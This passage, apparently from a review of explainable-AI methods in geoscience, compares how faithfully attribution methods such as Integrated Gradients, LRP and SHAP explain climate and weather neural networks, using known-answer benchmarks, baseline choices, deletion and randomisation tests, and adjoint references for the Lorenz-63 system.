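Mamalakis and colleagues measured the correlation between each explanation and the map of true contributions. The average correlation was about 0.8 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule and occlusion of one point at a time. It was almost zero for the plain gradient and for a smoothed version that averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input map.

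The gradient measures sensitivity, while the test is about contributions, so the gradient's result does not mean that it is wrong. If warmth at some location lowers the output, the slope there is negative, but a cold anomaly makes a positive contribution. Anomalies are cold as often as they are warm, so the signs of the slope and the contribution match only about half the time.

The α1β0 rule, the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, is flawed because it passes the sign of the network's output back to every input. When the output was positive, no point could get a negative score. In one example, the rule marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic had actually lowered it. Even with the signs ignored, the correlation in that example was only 0.58. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, gave similar results for positive outputs but is undefined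 for negative ones.

The α1β0 rule is supposed to drop inputs with a negative effect, so it is surprising that they get a score at all. A small network shows how this can happen. Let inputs $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, and let the network compute $h_1 = a + 4b$ and $h_2 = 3a$, then return $h_1 - h_2 = 2$. Input $a$ contributes 1 − 3 = −2 and $b$ contributes 4. The rule ignores $h_2$ because it lowers the output, and gives the full score of 2 to $h_1$. That score is split 1 to 4 between the inputs, so $a$ gets +0.4 and $b$ gets +1.6. The rule has counted $a$'s effect of +1 through $h_1$ but dropped its larger effect of −3 through $h_2$. If the same model is written in one layer, as $-2a + 4b$, the rule gives $a$ a score of zero. This fits the group's finding that the problem disappeared when they explained a linear model.

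The other methods scored 0.8, and most of the shortfall from 1 must come from the network. Integrated Gradients and occlusion are exact for any additive function, so they would score 1 on a perfect copy of the formula, but the network had learned a somewhat different function despite explaining 99% of the variance. Input×Gradient is not exact even for the formula (in the example above it gives 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 4), yet it scored just as well, which suggests that its own error was comparatively small. The benchmark therefore tests what the network learned as much as it tests the explanation methods.

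### Ten networks for the same task

Correlated inputs are the obvious suspect, because a network can move weight from one ocean point to its neighbour with little effect on accuracy. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested this by making the correlations stronger. They started with the observed correlations among 460 ocean points and mixed in, over nine steps, a matrix $\Sigma_{\text{ones}}$ in which every pair of points is perfectly correlated:

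$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i\,\Sigma_{\text{ones}}, \qquad w_i = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9.$$

Applied as written, this formula raises the correlations quickly. Two initially uncorrelated points have a correlation of 0.1 after one step, 0.85 after five, 0.94 after six and more than 0.999 after nine.

At each of the nine levels, the group invented a new additive response and trained ten networks at each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps), for a total of 360 networks. The ten networks in each set differed only in their random starting weights. The group then explained the outputs for 100 new maps using Input×Gradient and SHAP. For each map, they measured how well each network's explanation matched the true contributions and how well the ten explanations matched one another.

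Krell and colleagues had expected agreement with the truth to fall as the correlations grew. With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement did not fall, and at first it rose, which they suspect is because more uniform maps made the task easier. But the spread widened sharply at the sixth level, where some explanations were very close to the truth and others were far from it. The agreement between networks spread out in the same way, so a researcher who had trained only one network could not have known whether its explanation was close to the truth.

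With a million training maps, the explanations matched the truth closely at every level. Even when two points almost always agree, a million maps contain enough exceptions to reveal which one matters, especially since the invented output has no noise. A real monthly climate record that begins in 1850 has only about 2,100 maps, so the results for small training sets are more relevant.

The spread could have come from the networks or from the explanation methods. To find out which, the group altered the inputs and checked whether each network's output changed as its scores implied (the next section covers such tests). The results barely depended on the strength of the correlations, so the explanations seem to have stayed about as faithful as before, while the networks had learned different functions. Likewise, with the two sensors that always agree, each set of weights had its own correct explanation.

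Adding the SHAP values within two-by-two blocks of points brought the explanations much closer to the truth, so much of the disagreement was evidently about how to divide credit among neighbouring points. Krell and colleagues also ran SHAP with each block as a single input and got almost the same values as the sums. They take this as evidence that correlation does not make SHAP inaccurate, but it is weak evidence because the two calculations have to agree for any additive model. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, some of the same researchers found that the choice of how to group inputs could reverse the description of what the model was doing.

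The ten explanations tended to agree with one another on the same maps where they agreed with the correct explanation. This is the most useful result for real forecasts, because researchers who don't know the correct explanation can retrain a network several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less conclusive, because retrained networks can share an error. For instance, if training penalises large weights, every network may give equal importance to two overlapping instruments when the real system depends on only one of them.

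### Circles and squares

A second benchmark changed the ranking of the methods. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a convolutional network on images of circular and square frames, 65 pixels on a side, to decide which shape covered more pixels. It was right more than 99% of the time. When the network chooses squares, the correct explanation gives every pixel in a square a positive contribution, every pixel in a circle a negative one, and the blank background zero.

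| Method | Correlation with truth, temperature maps | Correlation with truth, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Input×Gradient and basic LRP | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| α1β0 LRP | 0.58 in one example, signs ignored | 0.1–0.2 |

(Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by working backward through a network's layers.)

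Composite LRP, the best method for circles and squares, uses the basic rule in the network's final layers and the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers before them. The basic rule preserves the signs where the network weighs squares against circles, and the α1β0 rule, which did badly on its own in both benchmarks, keeps the map smooth. Methods that rely on gradients give noisier maps, because in a deep network the gradient can change erratically from one pixel to the next. The noise was much worse in a network almost twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in simulated weather. Mamalakis and colleagues could draw no firm conclusions from Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients for that network. They conclude that no method is best for every network and recommend comparing several.

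The correct answer is less certain here than for the temperature maps. The group describes this task as additive too, but whether a pixel belongs to a square depends on the pixels around it. Giving every pixel in a square the same credit is a reasonable convention, but a network might recognise squares mainly by their corners. A faithful explanation would then highlight the corners and score lower. Composite LRP may score highly partly because it produces smooth maps and the chosen answer is also smooth.

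The group's next experiment does not depend on this convention. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the frames had the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed exactly the same. Deep SHAP's explanations hardly changed, but Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP, including the composite, gave the bodies of the frames a score of zero. Converting a temperature from kelvin to Celsius is the same kind of shift, so a change of units could alter an explanation without altering the forecast.

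The paper calls these methods "ignorant to zero input". For Integrated Gradients, the problem is that the baseline stayed at 0 when the blank background moved to −1. Moving the baseline to −1 as well restores the original scores exactly, because the path from baseline to input then passes through the same states as before. Input×Gradient and standard LRP have a built-in baseline of zero, so their users would have to shift the data instead.

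### One forecast and four baselines

In *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), the same three researchers examined how much the choice of baseline matters for a climate network. They used 80 simulations from one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but different natural fluctuations, such as the timing of El Niño. From one simulation's temperature map for a year, the network had to estimate the global temperature averaged over all 80. This required separating the warming shared by the simulations from the fluctuations. The network's average error on unseen simulations was 0.068°C.

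The researchers then explained one output, 15.4°C for the year 2022, using four baselines:

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
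| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, and a network with 12 hidden layers instead of two gave similar results. The large differences between the rows therefore come from the baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues see this dependence on the baseline as an advantage, because each baseline corresponds to a different scientific question. With the zero map, the question is why the output was 15.4°C and not 0°C. With the 1850–80 average, it is why the output was 1.3°C higher than for the pre-industrial climate, and with 2025, it is why 2022 came out slightly cooler.

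A linear model makes the reason clear. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline:

$$A_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

Using a zero map as the baseline changes each location's distance from the baseline but not its weight. The Himalayas average close to 0°C over the year, so they score little even if their weight is large. The tropics score highly because they are far from 0°C. The paper infers that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics, from sunlight and the greenhouse effect, keeps the planet above freezing. This overinterprets the explanation map, because a plain average of the temperatures, which does not model sunlight or greenhouse gases, would also get most of its 15.4°C from the warm regions.

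The 1850–80 baseline is more informative but also easy to misread. Mamalakis and colleagues use it to ask which regions made 2022 warmer. The polar regions had warmed strongly and certainly helped to raise the global average, yet their scores were negligible, so the map is wrong as an account of where the warming happened. It may still accurately show which regions the network relied on. The authors suggest that polar temperatures fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of the shared warming, which would make them of little use to the network.

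The comparison with 2025 is the best evidence of what the network learned. That year had a strong temperature pattern in the tropical Pacific, typical of the El Niño cycle, but the region did not stand out in the explanation. Since the temperatures there differed a lot between the two maps, the small scores mean that the network's average sensitivity there was low, as it must be to ignore natural fluctuations. The fine detail of the explanation is less reliable, because the network's typical error is more than a fifth of the 0.3°C to be explained.

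### The gas example with a different baseline

A new baseline can also change which input ranks first, as the pressure formula $f = x_1 x_2$ shows with density 2 and temperature 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both gave (3, 3). With a baseline of (1, 1), the baseline pressure is 1, so the scores have to add up to 6 − 1 = 5.

The Shapley value averages the effect of raising each variable over the two values of the other. Raising the density from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the pressure when the temperature is 1 and 3 when the temperature is 3, so density scores 2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 adds 2 when the density is 1 and 4 when the density is 2, so temperature scores 3.

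The path for Integrated Gradients is (1 + α, 1 + 2α), and the gradient along it is (1 + 2α, 1 + α), which averages (2, 1.5). Multiplying by the distances, 1 and 2, again gives (2, 3). Temperature now scores higher than density because it is further from its baseline. If the baseline were (2, 1), which has the same density as the input, the scores would be (0, 4), even though the formula would still depend on density in the same way.

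Some researchers average over many baselines instead of choosing one. *X-CAL* (2026), a study of fluid flows, uses Expected Gradients, which draws both the baseline and the point along the path at random. The scores add up to approximately the difference between the output and its average over the baselines. If half the baselines for the gas were (0, 0) and half (1, 1), the exact scores would be (2.5, 3), which add up to 6 − 0.5.

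Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include. The DIII-D scores used the 11 shots of one session, so they do not explain why a moment was riskier than usual for the machine.

### Baselines that the system never visits

No year in the simulations had a temperature of 0°C everywhere. The network's output for that map was close to 0°C, which looks sensible, but its training did not ensure this. The maps on the straight path from the zero map to 2022 are also strange. Halfway along, a tropical sea that is 27°C in 2022 is at 13.5°C, and an Antarctic plateau that is −50°C in 2022 is at −25°C. The path from the 1850–80 average is much safer, because every map on it blends two similar climates.

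*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict whole physical fields, recommends an average value as the baseline for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density or the permeability of rock. In its tests, zero and average baselines gave about the same measured faithfulness. The choice still matters because equally faithful explanations can differ, as (3, 3) and (2, 3) do for the gas. An average can also be unphysical, since the average of many weather maps has no storms and looks like no real day. Higgs and colleagues suggest alternatives, including the climatological average for the time of year, a reference forecast and another member of the same set of simulations.

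A better baseline can remove some errors. With the baseline (1, 1), the Shapley calculation never runs the gas model at zero temperature, so the model's faulty output there would not distort the scores as it did in the first section.

But even with a realistic baseline, an explanation method can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose that every gas in the data has a temperature 1.5 times its density. The baseline (1, 1.5) and the input (2, 3) are both realistic, but the Shapley calculation also needs (2, 1.5) and (1, 3), which never occur. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem here because its straight path from baseline to input keeps the ratio fixed. If the relationship were curved, for example if temperature rose with the square of density, the path would also include unrealistic states. Conditional Shapley values use only realistic inputs, though they can give credit to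 inputs that the model does not use.

For the global-temperature network, these problems probably had little effect on the comparison between methods. The task is close to linear, so the gradient changes little along any path. The authors think this is why Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP agreed so well. The two methods would be less likely to agree on a strongly nonlinear forecaster, and their agreement would be more informative.

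### How far the additive problem represents real forecasts

Mamalakis and colleagues concede that an additive function may not represent more complex physical problems. They defend it by arguing that a benchmark needs contributions that anyone can derive and enough nonlinearity to resemble climate prediction, and they point to the function's different responses to warm and cold anomalies. They also found that the highest outputs occurred with maps that resemble La Niña and the lowest with maps that resemble El Niño, which fits the importance of the El Niño–La Niña cycle for real climate extremes.

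The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. El Niño and La Niña dominate the observed correlations, which the group used to generate both the maps and the slopes. Many random responses built this way would probably have extremes of the same kind. The resemblance comes mostly from the realistic inputs and is weak evidence that real rainfall is a sum of separate effects.

In physical systems, the effect of one input often depends on another. In the J-TEXT tokamak, whether a density was dangerous depended on the plasma current. Heavy rain needs both moist air and something to lift it. The additive benchmark does not test how methods handle such interactions, and some methods that tied on it behave very differently on a product. For the gas with a zero baseline, occlusion overshoots just as Input×Gradient did, giving (6, 6) where Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3). Mamalakis and colleagues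 warn that their four best methods might not do as well when inputs interact.

A more complicated formula would not simply fix this, because additivity also makes the correct answer unique. When the effects of the inputs add up, removing one input changes the output by the same amount regardless of the values of the others, so Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion must agree. When inputs interact, their joint effect can be divided among them in more than one way. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divided it differently for $x_1^2 x_2$, and we cannot tell which division to prefer from the formula alone.

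The benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. The α1β0 rule lost the sign of contributions in an easy problem with an undisputed answer, so there is good reason not to use it alone to explain forecasts of quantities. Passing shows only that a method works when the inputs do not interact. Higgs and colleagues studied a chaotic system whose inputs do interact, and used its governing equations to calculate a separate reference for each family of methods.

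## Checking explanations of climate networks without a known answer

Unlike the invented temperature maps, real climate data have no formula for the correct explanation, but researchers can still test whether an explanation has properties that a correct one should have. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of such tests to climate science in *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI stands for explainable AI). They trained two networks to infer the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. The maps, each with 13,680 grid points, came from 40 runs of one climate model covering 1920 to 2080. A fully connected network, which treats the map as a list of numbers, chose the right decade 67% of the time, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring points, did so 71% of the time.

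### Five properties and how to compute them

The group scored explanation methods on five properties, with two measures for each. The main ones work as follows:

- Robustness: a small change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. The group added slight noise to each map ten times and recorded the largest change in the explanation, relative to the size of the noise.
- Faithfulness: replacing the inputs with the highest scores should change the network's output. A deletion test measures this.
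- Randomisation: the explanation should change when the network's weights do. A randomisation test measures this.
- Complexity: the explanation should concentrate on a few inputs. The group used the Gini index, familiar as a measure of income inequality, which is near 1 when a few points have almost all the score.
- Localisation: the highest scores should fall where the user expects them. The group chose part of the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change, and computed what share of the top-scoring 10% of points lay inside it.

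In symbols, with $A(x)$ for the explanation of map $x$ and $\delta$ for the added noise, the robustness measure is

$$\max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert A(x) - A(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

To put all the measures on one scale, Bommer and colleagues compared each method's result $q$ with the result $q_r$ for a random explanation and the perfect result $q^*$:

$$S = \frac{q - q_r}{q^* - q_r}.$$

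A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than random.

| Property | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | All methods similar (0.85–0.93) | Large differences; composite LRP best |
| Faithfulness | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP best (up to about 0.6) | Same three best; composite LRP and Deep SHAP weaker |
| Randomisation | Gradient methods best | Gradient methods best |
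| Complexity | Attribution methods somewhat better | Same, except α1β0 LRP and Deep SHAP |
| Localisation | All low; α1β0 LRP best | All low; FusionGrad best, composite LRP worst |

(Gradient methods are the plain gradient and versions that average it over noisy copies. FusionGrad adds noise to both the map and the network's weights.)

Only faithfulness and randomisation test whether an explanation describes the network. Localisation tests plausibility, since the user picks the region that the explanation should highlight. Complexity gives better scores to maps that are easy to read, although a network that relies on the whole ocean should have a diffuse explanation.

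The localisation scores are also less poor than they look. None exceeded 0.33 on the skill score that the group used to compare the networks, but this score could not get much above 0.4, because the chosen region contains only about 4% of the grid points and so could fill less than half of the top 10%. However, the fully connected network also scored low on a second measure without this ceiling.

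Bommer and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are inherently less faithful. But a deletion test measures how much each input contributes to the forecast, so a method that correctly gives the forecast's sensitivity to each input can still score badly, as in the invented climate.

### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

For their deletion test, Bommer and colleagues ranked a map's grid points by score and replaced the top 1% with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus some noise. They ran the network again and recorded whether it still predicted the same decade. They repeated this in steps of 1% up to half the map, and averaged the results over 50 maps. The sooner the prediction changed, the better the explanation scored.

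The second measure replaced 40 random points at a time and checked whether the sum of their scores matched the change in the output. Some gradient methods had negative skill on this measure.

A deletion test needs a control, because damaging any part of the input may change the forecast. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) counts an explanation as passing only if replacing its top-ranked time steps changes the forecast clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked ones. On a weather series, Integrated Gradients passed at 49% of the forecast steps and a random ranking at 7%.

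If replacing the highest-scored inputs changes the model's output no more than replacing random ones, the ranking is probably a poor description of what the model uses. The main exception is when inputs overlap, because the model may get the same information from other inputs. Passing the test is not evidence that the ranking reflects the physics. For the gas model that never used temperature, an explanation that gave density all the credit would pass, because replacing the density changes the model's output and replacing the temperature does not.

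### Scrambling the weights

In a randomisation test, the researcher explains a forecast, randomly replaces or perturbs the network's trained weights, explains the new forecast for the same input with the same method, and compares the two maps. Bommer and colleagues did this layer by layer, starting from the output, and averaged the correlations between the maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another version, in which researchers shuffle the training labels and train a second network on them. That network can only memorise noise, so its explanations should differ from the original's.

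Two maps can be similar just because both reflect the input. If a method multiplies each score by the input, a strong warm anomaly may stand out whatever the weights are. This may be why attribution methods had lower randomisation scores than gradients. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based weather models, includes controls for this. It scrambles all the weights at once, using five random seeds, and compares the trained network's explanation with those of the scrambled networks and with the input. For reference, it also compares the scrambled networks' explanations with one another and with the input.

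Most scores in such a model are almost zero because each part of the forecast depends on a limited area. These near-zero scores would inflate rank correlation, a common measure of similarity in these tests, so *GNN-VIEW* avoids it.

*GeoXplain* (2026) reports randomisation tests on Aurora, a large learned weather model. The tests covered explanations of forecasts of humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. The explanations resembled the originals less as more of the network was randomised, and they collapsed completely once the randomisation reached the layers that read the input. *GeoXplain* describes passing such tests as necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

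The test can expose a method that mostly redraws its input, but passing it does not show that an explanation is correct. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the output as scores would pass perfectly. A mediocre result does not always mean the method is at fault. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times its value, so correct explanations of two different models can share some of the input's pattern.

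### Broken balances and replacement values

Deletion tests come from image recognition, where covering part of a photograph with a grey square is an acceptable way to remove information. In the atmosphere, variables constrain one another. Away from the equator, large-scale winds roughly follow the pressure pattern, so a test that removes a low-pressure centre but leaves the winds circling around it creates a state that no weather system produces. The forecast may then change because the input is unrealistic, not because the model relies on the pressure.

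The result also depends on the replacement value, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) show in *TempShap* how large this effect can be. They used data from a weather station, an electrical transformer and currency markets, and trained three types of model three times on each dataset, for 27 runs in total. Their method uses Shapley values to rank every variable at every time step by how much it reduces the forecast error. They compared it with PAX-TS, which ranks inputs by altering them locally.

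| Replacement for deleted inputs | Runs in which the Shapley ranking beat PAX-TS | Median score of the Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 24 of 27 | 0.93 |
| Value estimated from the remaining inputs | 3 of 27 | 0.10 |

Both rows use the same rankings, models and test data. The score is higher when accuracy falls early in the deletion, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.10 means that deleting the top-ranked inputs did little early damage when the replacements were realistic, probably because the remaining inputs contained much of the same information. For the transformer data, some of the estimated values were worse than plain averages. With those data left out, the Shapley ranking still did poorly and beat a simpler ranking, based on removing one input at a time, in only five of 18 runs.

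As with marginal and conditional Shapley values, the right replacement depends on the purpose. A paper that reports a single deletion score should state which replacement it used. A method's lead over other methods means little if it disappears with the other replacement.

Two deletion tests can disagree on the same data. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) compared Shapley methods on recordings of walking, heartbeats and everyday sounds. For a model that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk, filling gaps with values from other recordings did better on one standard test, and filling them with average values did better on another. The paper tested each method with that method's own replacement values, so some of the disagreement may come from the tests rather than the explanations.

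### When an unstable explanation is correct

Higgs and colleagues object to robustness as a criterion for explanations because many physical systems respond strongly to small changes near a threshold. An explanation that changes abruptly there may be accurate.

The pressure gauge whose needle cannot go past 4 is a simple case. At density 1.3 and temperature 3, the reading is 3.9 and the gradient is (3, 1.3). At density 1.4 and the same temperature, the needle is at its limit and the gradient is (0, 0). Both gradients are exactly right, but a change of 0.1 in density completely changes the explanation, and the robustness measure is about 33. A method that blended the two gradients would score better on robustness but give wrong explanations on both sides of the limit.

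Low robustness, where small changes to the input alter an explanation a lot, can come from the model or from the explanation method. If the forecast or its slope also changes abruptly, the explanation may be reflecting the model's behavior. If the forecast responds smoothly, the method is more likely the cause. Gradients can be checked more directly by changing an input slightly, running the model again and comparing the change in the forecast with the change the gradient predicts.

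### Altering a weather system as a whole

Higgs and colleagues suggest altering physically coherent groups of inputs together, and call these groups "super-features". A super-feature might be several physically linked fields or one connected structure such as a storm. To test whether a forecast depends on a particular low-pressure system, a researcher could replace the pressure and winds around it with those from a calmer day, blend the edges and run the model again. As a control, the researcher would do the same to another low of similar strength elsewhere on the map.

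They also suggest strengthening a feature that the explanation highlights. If deepening a low does not strengthen the surface winds in the forecast, the model has probably learned something wrong. This tests physical fidelity because the expected response comes from meteorology, not from the explanation.

Grouping hides which part of the storm mattered, and a poor blend leaves an edge that the network may respond to. The groups also have to suit the data. In Papillon and colleagues' artificial recordings of periodic motion, every time window contains much the same information, so dividing credit among windows is nearly meaningless. On one such data set, the error of one Shapley method (one minus its correlation with the exact values) fell from 0.87 to 0.22 when it scored body joints instead of time windows. Overall, they found that the choice of groups mattered more than the choice of replacement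 values.

### Matching a rainfall forecast to individual cyclones

Most climate studies compare an average explanation map with a broad region where experts expect a signal. *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors* (Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski, 2026) uses a more demanding test, comparing each forecast's explanation with the weather systems present that day. The convolutional network forecasts heavy rain in Western Norway, defined as a regional average above 23.2 millimetres in a day. It takes one day's maps of wind and surface pressure and gives the probability of heavy rain on that day and each of the next six. Cyclones from the North Atlantic cause most of these events, so the researchers knew that a good forecast should depend on them.

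They explained the forecasts for all 840 heavy-rain days between 1979 and 2024 with composite LRP. On each map they marked connected patches of high positive scores, and matched a patch to a cyclone if any part of it lay within 500 kilometres of the cyclone's centre. The cyclone positions came from a separate tracking program run on the same weather record.

| Days before the rain | Forecasts matched to a cyclone |
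|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 34% |

The decline is roughly as expected, since many of the cyclones had not yet formed at the longer lead times. The matched cyclones were also stronger than usual, with a median central pressure of 969 hectopascals compared with 997 for all tracked lows. The pressure scores peaked at the centre of the cyclone. The wind scores peaked about 500 kilometres out, mostly ahead of the cyclone and to the right of its path, where winds are often strongest.

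All of this is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The researchers compared them with what meteorologists expect, with unusual care, but did not delete a cyclone from the input or scramble the network's weights. They acknowledge that the method finds a statistical alignment, not a causal link, but they also write that the forecasts are "based on the correct weather features".

The same-day figure is the least informative, because there is usually a cyclone just off Norway on a day of heavy rain, and a network that always relied on that patch of sea would also match often. The matches one and two days ahead are better evidence, because the cyclones are then scattered further upstream and the highlighted patches have moved with them. But deep cyclones also produce the largest anomalies in the input, so an explanation that mostly highlighted large anomalies would find them even in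 a network with random weights. A randomisation test would show how much of the 72% at two days is due to training.

The choice of method adds to this concern, because a map's clarity is not evidence that it is correct. Integrated Gradients gave similar but much noisier maps, and the researchers preferred LRP partly because its maps were easier to interpret physically. In Bommer and colleagues' convolutional network, composite LRP gave more robust but less faithful explanations, although it was the best method for the circles and squares.

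This study would be a good place to try the super-feature test because the researchers already know which cyclone each forecast supposedly depends on. They could remove that cyclone from the wind and pressure fields together and see whether this lowers the probability of heavy rain more than removing an unmatched cyclone of the same depth does.

### When explanation methods disagree

Bommer and colleagues tested explanation methods because the methods can disagree. For the year 2068, for example, Deep SHAP and basic LRP agreed about Australia and much of the Antarctic but gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic. A climate scientist could conclude from one map that the cooling there helped the network identify the decade, and from the other that it hindered the network. Both methods used the average temperature at each point as their baseline, so different baselines cannot explain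 the disagreement.

Researchers often choose an explanation method because it is popular or easy to obtain, according to work that Bommer and colleagues cite. Higgs and colleagues found that most attribution studies in Earth science rely on an expert to separate physical signals from artefacts of the method. Other researchers look for agreement between methods. In one study of global temperature, occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all highlighted similar regions. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. Basic LRP and Input×Gradient, for example, are similar enough that they often count as one piece of evidence.

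Bommer and colleagues recommend a more systematic procedure in which researchers decide which properties matter for the task, score the candidate methods on them and choose the best. They chose basic LRP for the fully connected network and concluded that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic cooling. They also advise adding a gradient method, because LRP did worse on randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, similarly recommends that authors publish a randomisation test, a faithfulness or deletion score, a stability score and the known weaknesses of their method.

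Such scores are a reasonable way to discard bad methods, but they cannot settle the dispute about 2068 because they are averages over 50 maps. A method with a faithfulness skill of 0.6 can easily be wrong about one patch of ocean. Bommer and colleagues could settle most of the dispute by replacing the whole cooling patch with average temperatures, blending it into its surroundings and checking whether the network's probability for the correct decade goes down or up.

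## Forecasting convection when the equations are known

Tests like those on the climate networks can show that an explanation is faithful to a network, but not that the network depends on its inputs the way the atmosphere does. Researchers who know a system's equations can calculate how the system responds to small changes and compare this with the network's response. Two studies from 2026 did so for convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Both found that a network can forecast well without having fully learned the system's responses.

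### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

To find out which features of today's weather a forecast depends on, meteorologists can change one feature, run the model again and compare the forecasts. But Errico (1997) points out in *What Is an Adjoint Model?* that this shows the effect of only that change, and that another change of similar size and location may have a very different effect.

The alternative is to differentiate the model. Suppose that it turns an initial state $a$ into a forecast $b$. A tangent-linear model gives the change in the forecast that results from a small change in the initial state:

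$$\delta b = L\,\delta a, \qquad L_{jk} = \frac{\partial b_j}{\partial a_k}.$$

The matrix $L$ is the model's Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A forecast consists of many short time steps, so $L = L_N \cdots L_2 L_1$, a product of simpler matrices, one for each step.

An adjoint applies the same matrices, transposed and in reverse order, to the gradient of a single forecast quantity $J$, such as the central pressure of a cyclone:

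$$\nabla_a J = L_1^{\mathsf T} L_2^{\mathsf T} \cdots L_N^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_b J.$$

The tangent-linear model calculates the effect of one perturbation on every output. A single adjoint calculation instead gives the sensitivity of one output, such as the cyclone's pressure, to every input, including the temperature, wind and humidity at every grid point.

The Lorenz-63 system is small enough to show both. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

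$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the overturning, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences in the fluid. Suppose the state is (1, 2, 20) and a time step simply adds 0.01 times each rate of change. The Jacobian of that step is

$$L_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 & 0 \\ 0.08 & 0.99 & -0.01 \\ 0.02 & 0.01 & 0.973 \end{pmatrix}.$$

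If $y$ starts 0.1 higher, the tangent-linear model multiplies the second column by 0.1, and the three variables end the step higher by 0.01, 0.099 and 0.001. If $J$ is the new value of $z$, the adjoint returns the third row, (0.02, 0.01, 0.973). Multiplying its middle entry by 0.1 gives the same change in $z$, 0.001.

A neural network is also a sequence of simple steps, called layers. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, multiplies the layers' transposed Jacobians in the same backward order. When continued back to the inputs, it gives the plain gradient, which is therefore the network's own adjoint. *Fast automated adjoints for spectral PDE solvers* (Skene and Burns, 2025) describes adjoint methods as the basis of backpropagation. The calculation is the same for a physics model and a network, but each result describes only the model that was differentiated. If the network's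 gradient agrees with the physics model's adjoint at a given state, the network has physical fidelity for small changes around that state, to the extent that the physics model is right.

Both are linear approximations, so they become less accurate for larger perturbations and longer forecasts. According to the American Meteorological Society's *Tangent linear approximation*, the approximation generally holds for two to three days for large weather systems outside the tropics, in models without moisture. Errico adds that most adjoints of weather models at the time also omitted or simplified some physical processes. Neither problem is serious for Lorenz-63 over a short forecast.

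### Three references for the Lorenz-63 system

Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast $x$, $y$ and $z$ from their values 0.25 time units earlier (25 steps of the numerical solution). The data came from a single run of 200,000 steps. The network had an R² of 0.9999 on the last fifth of the run, which they kept for testing.

They then built three references by taking the formulas of common explanation methods and replacing the network's derivatives with those of the Lorenz equations, so the references contain nothing from the network. In the table, $L_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ over the whole forecast, and $x'$ is the baseline, here the average state.

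| Reference | Formula for input $i$ and output $j$ | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | $L_{ji}$ | Plain gradient |
| State-weighted | $x_i L_{ji}$ | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | $(x_i - x_i')$ times the average of $L_{ji}$ between $x'$ and $x$ | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

Only the first is an established quantity in meteorology. Higgs and colleagues introduced the other two so that they could compare each method's output with the correct value of the quantity it estimates. The inputs interact through the products $xz$ and $xy$, unlike those in the additive climate benchmark.

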